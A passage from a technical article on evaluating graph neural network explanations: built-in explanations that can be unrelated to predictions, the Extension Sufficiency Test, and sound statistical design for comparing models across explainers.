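AMIGA's scores depend on a reference, much as DeepLIFT's do. The model centres each effect so that its average over the training graphs is zero, and the study ranks nodes by the absolute value of the score z_v. Suppose each house node contributes 1 before centring, every other node contributes 0, and a share p of the nodes are in houses. After centring, the scores are 1 − p for house nodes and −p for the others, so the house nodes rank first if p is below 0.5 and last if it is above 0.5. Ranking by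 the signed score would avoid this reversal, but it would rank evidence for a low count last.

### Explanations unrelated to the prediction

In an additive model, the scores are at least terms of the output. Many other self-explaining models use an extractor to select a subgraph and a classifier that receives only that subgraph. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* proves that this design doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation, even though the classifier can't use anything outside the subgraph.

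In the paper's main example, the label depends on whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the label. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node if blue is in the majority and the green node otherwise. The classifier learns that violet means yes and green means no. Accuracy is perfect, but the explanation only encodes the answer that the extractor has already worked out.

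For five published model designs, the theorem shows that such a solution can reach the lowest possible loss. For this to hold, all graphs must share as many single nodes as there are classes, and the extractor must make yes-or-no selections. An equally good solution swaps the two codes, so that green means yes. Two models with the same accuracy could therefore give opposite explanations for the same class.

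Recall would expose this example, since neither the green nor the violet node is a reasoning node. But a model can also learn to produce whatever explanation scores well against a list. In a second experiment, the researchers added a term to the training loss that pushed the extractor towards explanations they had picked in advance, such as punctuation marks or background pixels. The explanations matched the chosen ones with an F1 score above 0.92 in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy fell by at most two percentage points and sometimes rose.

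The same method works with reasoning nodes as the target. The researchers trained models whose explanations closely matched the human-defined ones, but whose predictions also relied on attributes the explanations left out. High recall from a built-in explanation is therefore weak evidence of what the model relies on if the developer trained it on the list of reasoning nodes or tuned it to agree with that list.

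Unrelated explanations also arise without manipulation. On images of handwritten digits converted to graphs, SMGNN, a model with built-in explanations, classified 87% correctly, but its explanations had an AUROC of only 0.43 for identifying the digit's nodes and sometimes highlighted the background. GSAT's built-in explanations were better, with an AUROC of 0.83, and it classified 95% correctly.

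To find the bad ones, the researchers propose the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST). It keeps the explanation, restores different parts of the rest of the graph, and checks whether the prediction ever changes:

EST(R, G) = the largest d( f(G), f(G′) ) over all G′ with R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G

Here R is the explanation, d measures the difference between two predictions, and in practice the test samples 50 graphs G′. For example, suppose a graph has three red nodes, two blue nodes and one green node, and the model answers no and selects the green node as the explanation. If only the green node is kept, the numbers of red and blue nodes are equal (both zero), so the answer is still no and the explanation passes an ordinary sufficiency test. If only two red nodes are removed, blue has the majority, so the answer changes and EST rejects the explanation.

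EST rejected at least 48% of the deliberately misleading explanations in every combination of model and dataset, while several standard measures rejected almost none in some combinations. But EST can also reject a good explanation when G′ is unlike the training data, and it can't detect explanations that are too large. On a dataset of film-review sentences, GSAT highlighted the whole sentence and EST rejected nothing. Recall@k can detect this problem because expected recall is at chance when every node has the same score.

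Tremblay, Ricaud and Bianchi (2026), in *A Generalized Tikhonov Layer for Interpretable-by-design Graph Neural Networks*, respond to this result with a model that has no separate extractor and classifier. A single layer replaces the nodes' features X by RX, where

R = (p(L) + Q)^(−1) Q

L is a matrix that describes the graph's edges, p is a learned polynomial, and Q contains one positive importance score q_v for each node. A node with a large q_v keeps its own features, while a node with a small q_v takes values determined by the graph around it. Tremblay, Ricaud and Bianchi prove that changing the scores always changes R, so the scores can't be a detached label like the one in the red and blue example. They acknowledge that the network that computes the scores could still learn to encode the answer in them.

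Even without such a code, a node that keeps its own features does not necessarily matter to the prediction. Suppose all six nodes of the earlier graph have the same very large q_v. The layer then passes the marks on unchanged, and adding them up gives Model B. Ranking the nodes by q_v ties all six, so the expected Recall@2 is 1/3, while Input × Gradient gives 1 on the same computation. The built-in scores correctly describe what the layer does, but they don't show which nodes had marks.

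### One fixed explainer, the best one or the average

A study that wants a single number for each model has three obvious ways to get it. On the four architectures and four explainers in the Grid table, they disagree about the winner:

| Rule | GCN | GIN | Set2Set | GraphConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer only | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| SubgraphX only | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Best of the four | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
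| Average of the four | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Using one fixed explainer is fair in that every model goes through the same procedure. It suits a team that has already chosen a tool and wants a model that works with it. But it is a poor measure of the models themselves, because the tool may fit one architecture better than another. The GCN leads the GIN by 0.41 with GNNExplainer but trails it by 0.05 with SubgraphX.

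Using the best explainer for each model shows how well that model can be explained, and it doesn't penalise an unusual architecture for the failures of tools built for other architectures. Here it makes the GCN, GIN and GraphConv almost equal. But someone with real data has no list of reasoning nodes to show which explainer is best. The choice has to be based on synthetic tasks, and Longa and colleagues found that the best explainer differed between tasks. They also selected by class, keeping only the better-explained one for each pair when they ranked the architectures. On House-Color, for example, the GCN's AUROC under Grad-CAM was 0.14 for one class and 0.93 for the other.

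Averaging over several explainers makes it harder to pick a favourable one, but the average depends on which explainers are included. In the table, the GCN is slightly ahead of GraphConv, but adding the other three explainers with results for both architectures puts GraphConv ahead, at 0.72 to 0.67. Near-duplicate explainers can also skew the average. On networks where Input × Gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT give identical scores, including all three counts one result three times.

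The full table is therefore the most useful result, and it is safer to report any of these summaries with the table than instead of it. If one model scores best in every column, the choice of summary hardly matters.

### A design for comparing models

A sound comparison would follow these steps:

1. Train every model on the same graphs with several seeds, and compare versions with similar accuracy. If one model can't reach the accuracy of the others, report it separately.
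2. Fix k, the conversion from feature or edge scores to node scores, the treatment of signs and ties, and the reference input before looking at any recall.
3. Run every explainer on every model, using only test graphs that all the models classify correctly. Mark the pairs that can't run instead of leaving them out of an average.
4. Add each model's built-in scores as a separate column, and test them with something like EST.
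5. Give the chance level for each task and the recall of an untrained copy of each model.
6. If the study also reports the best explainer for each model, choose it on one set of graphs and report its recall on another.

Two models can have the same accuracy but work differently. For example, two networks with perfect accuracy could use different parts of a motif, which might explain a difference in recall.

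The number of training seeds limits how small a difference the study can detect. If recall has a standard deviation of 0.10 between training runs, a comparison of two models with ten runs each has a standard error of 0.10 × √(2/10) ≈ 0.045. A gap of 0.05 is then barely larger than the standard error. The study would need about 32 runs of each model for that gap to equal two standard errors. GNNExplainer's output also varies between runs on the same trained model, so it needs several runs on each trained model.

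To check whether the choice of explainer affects the comparison, one can subtract one gap from another:

interaction = (recall of B − recall of A under explainer 1) − (recall of B − recall of A under explainer 2)

A value near zero means the two explainers give nearly the same gap between the models. For Models A and B, the gap is 2/3 under Input × Gradient and 0 under DeepLIFT, so the interaction is 2/3, as large as the biggest gap. With trained models, the interaction needs its own standard error, computed over the same seeds.

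If Model B has higher recall than Model A under every explainer, it is easier to explain with those tools, but it doesn't necessarily rely more on the reasoning nodes. In the first table of this section, Model B's recall is always at least as high as Model A's, yet both models rely on the same two nodes. Changing the input tests this reliance more directly and needs no explainer. In both models, clearing the marks on nodes 1 and 2 changes the answer from yes to no.
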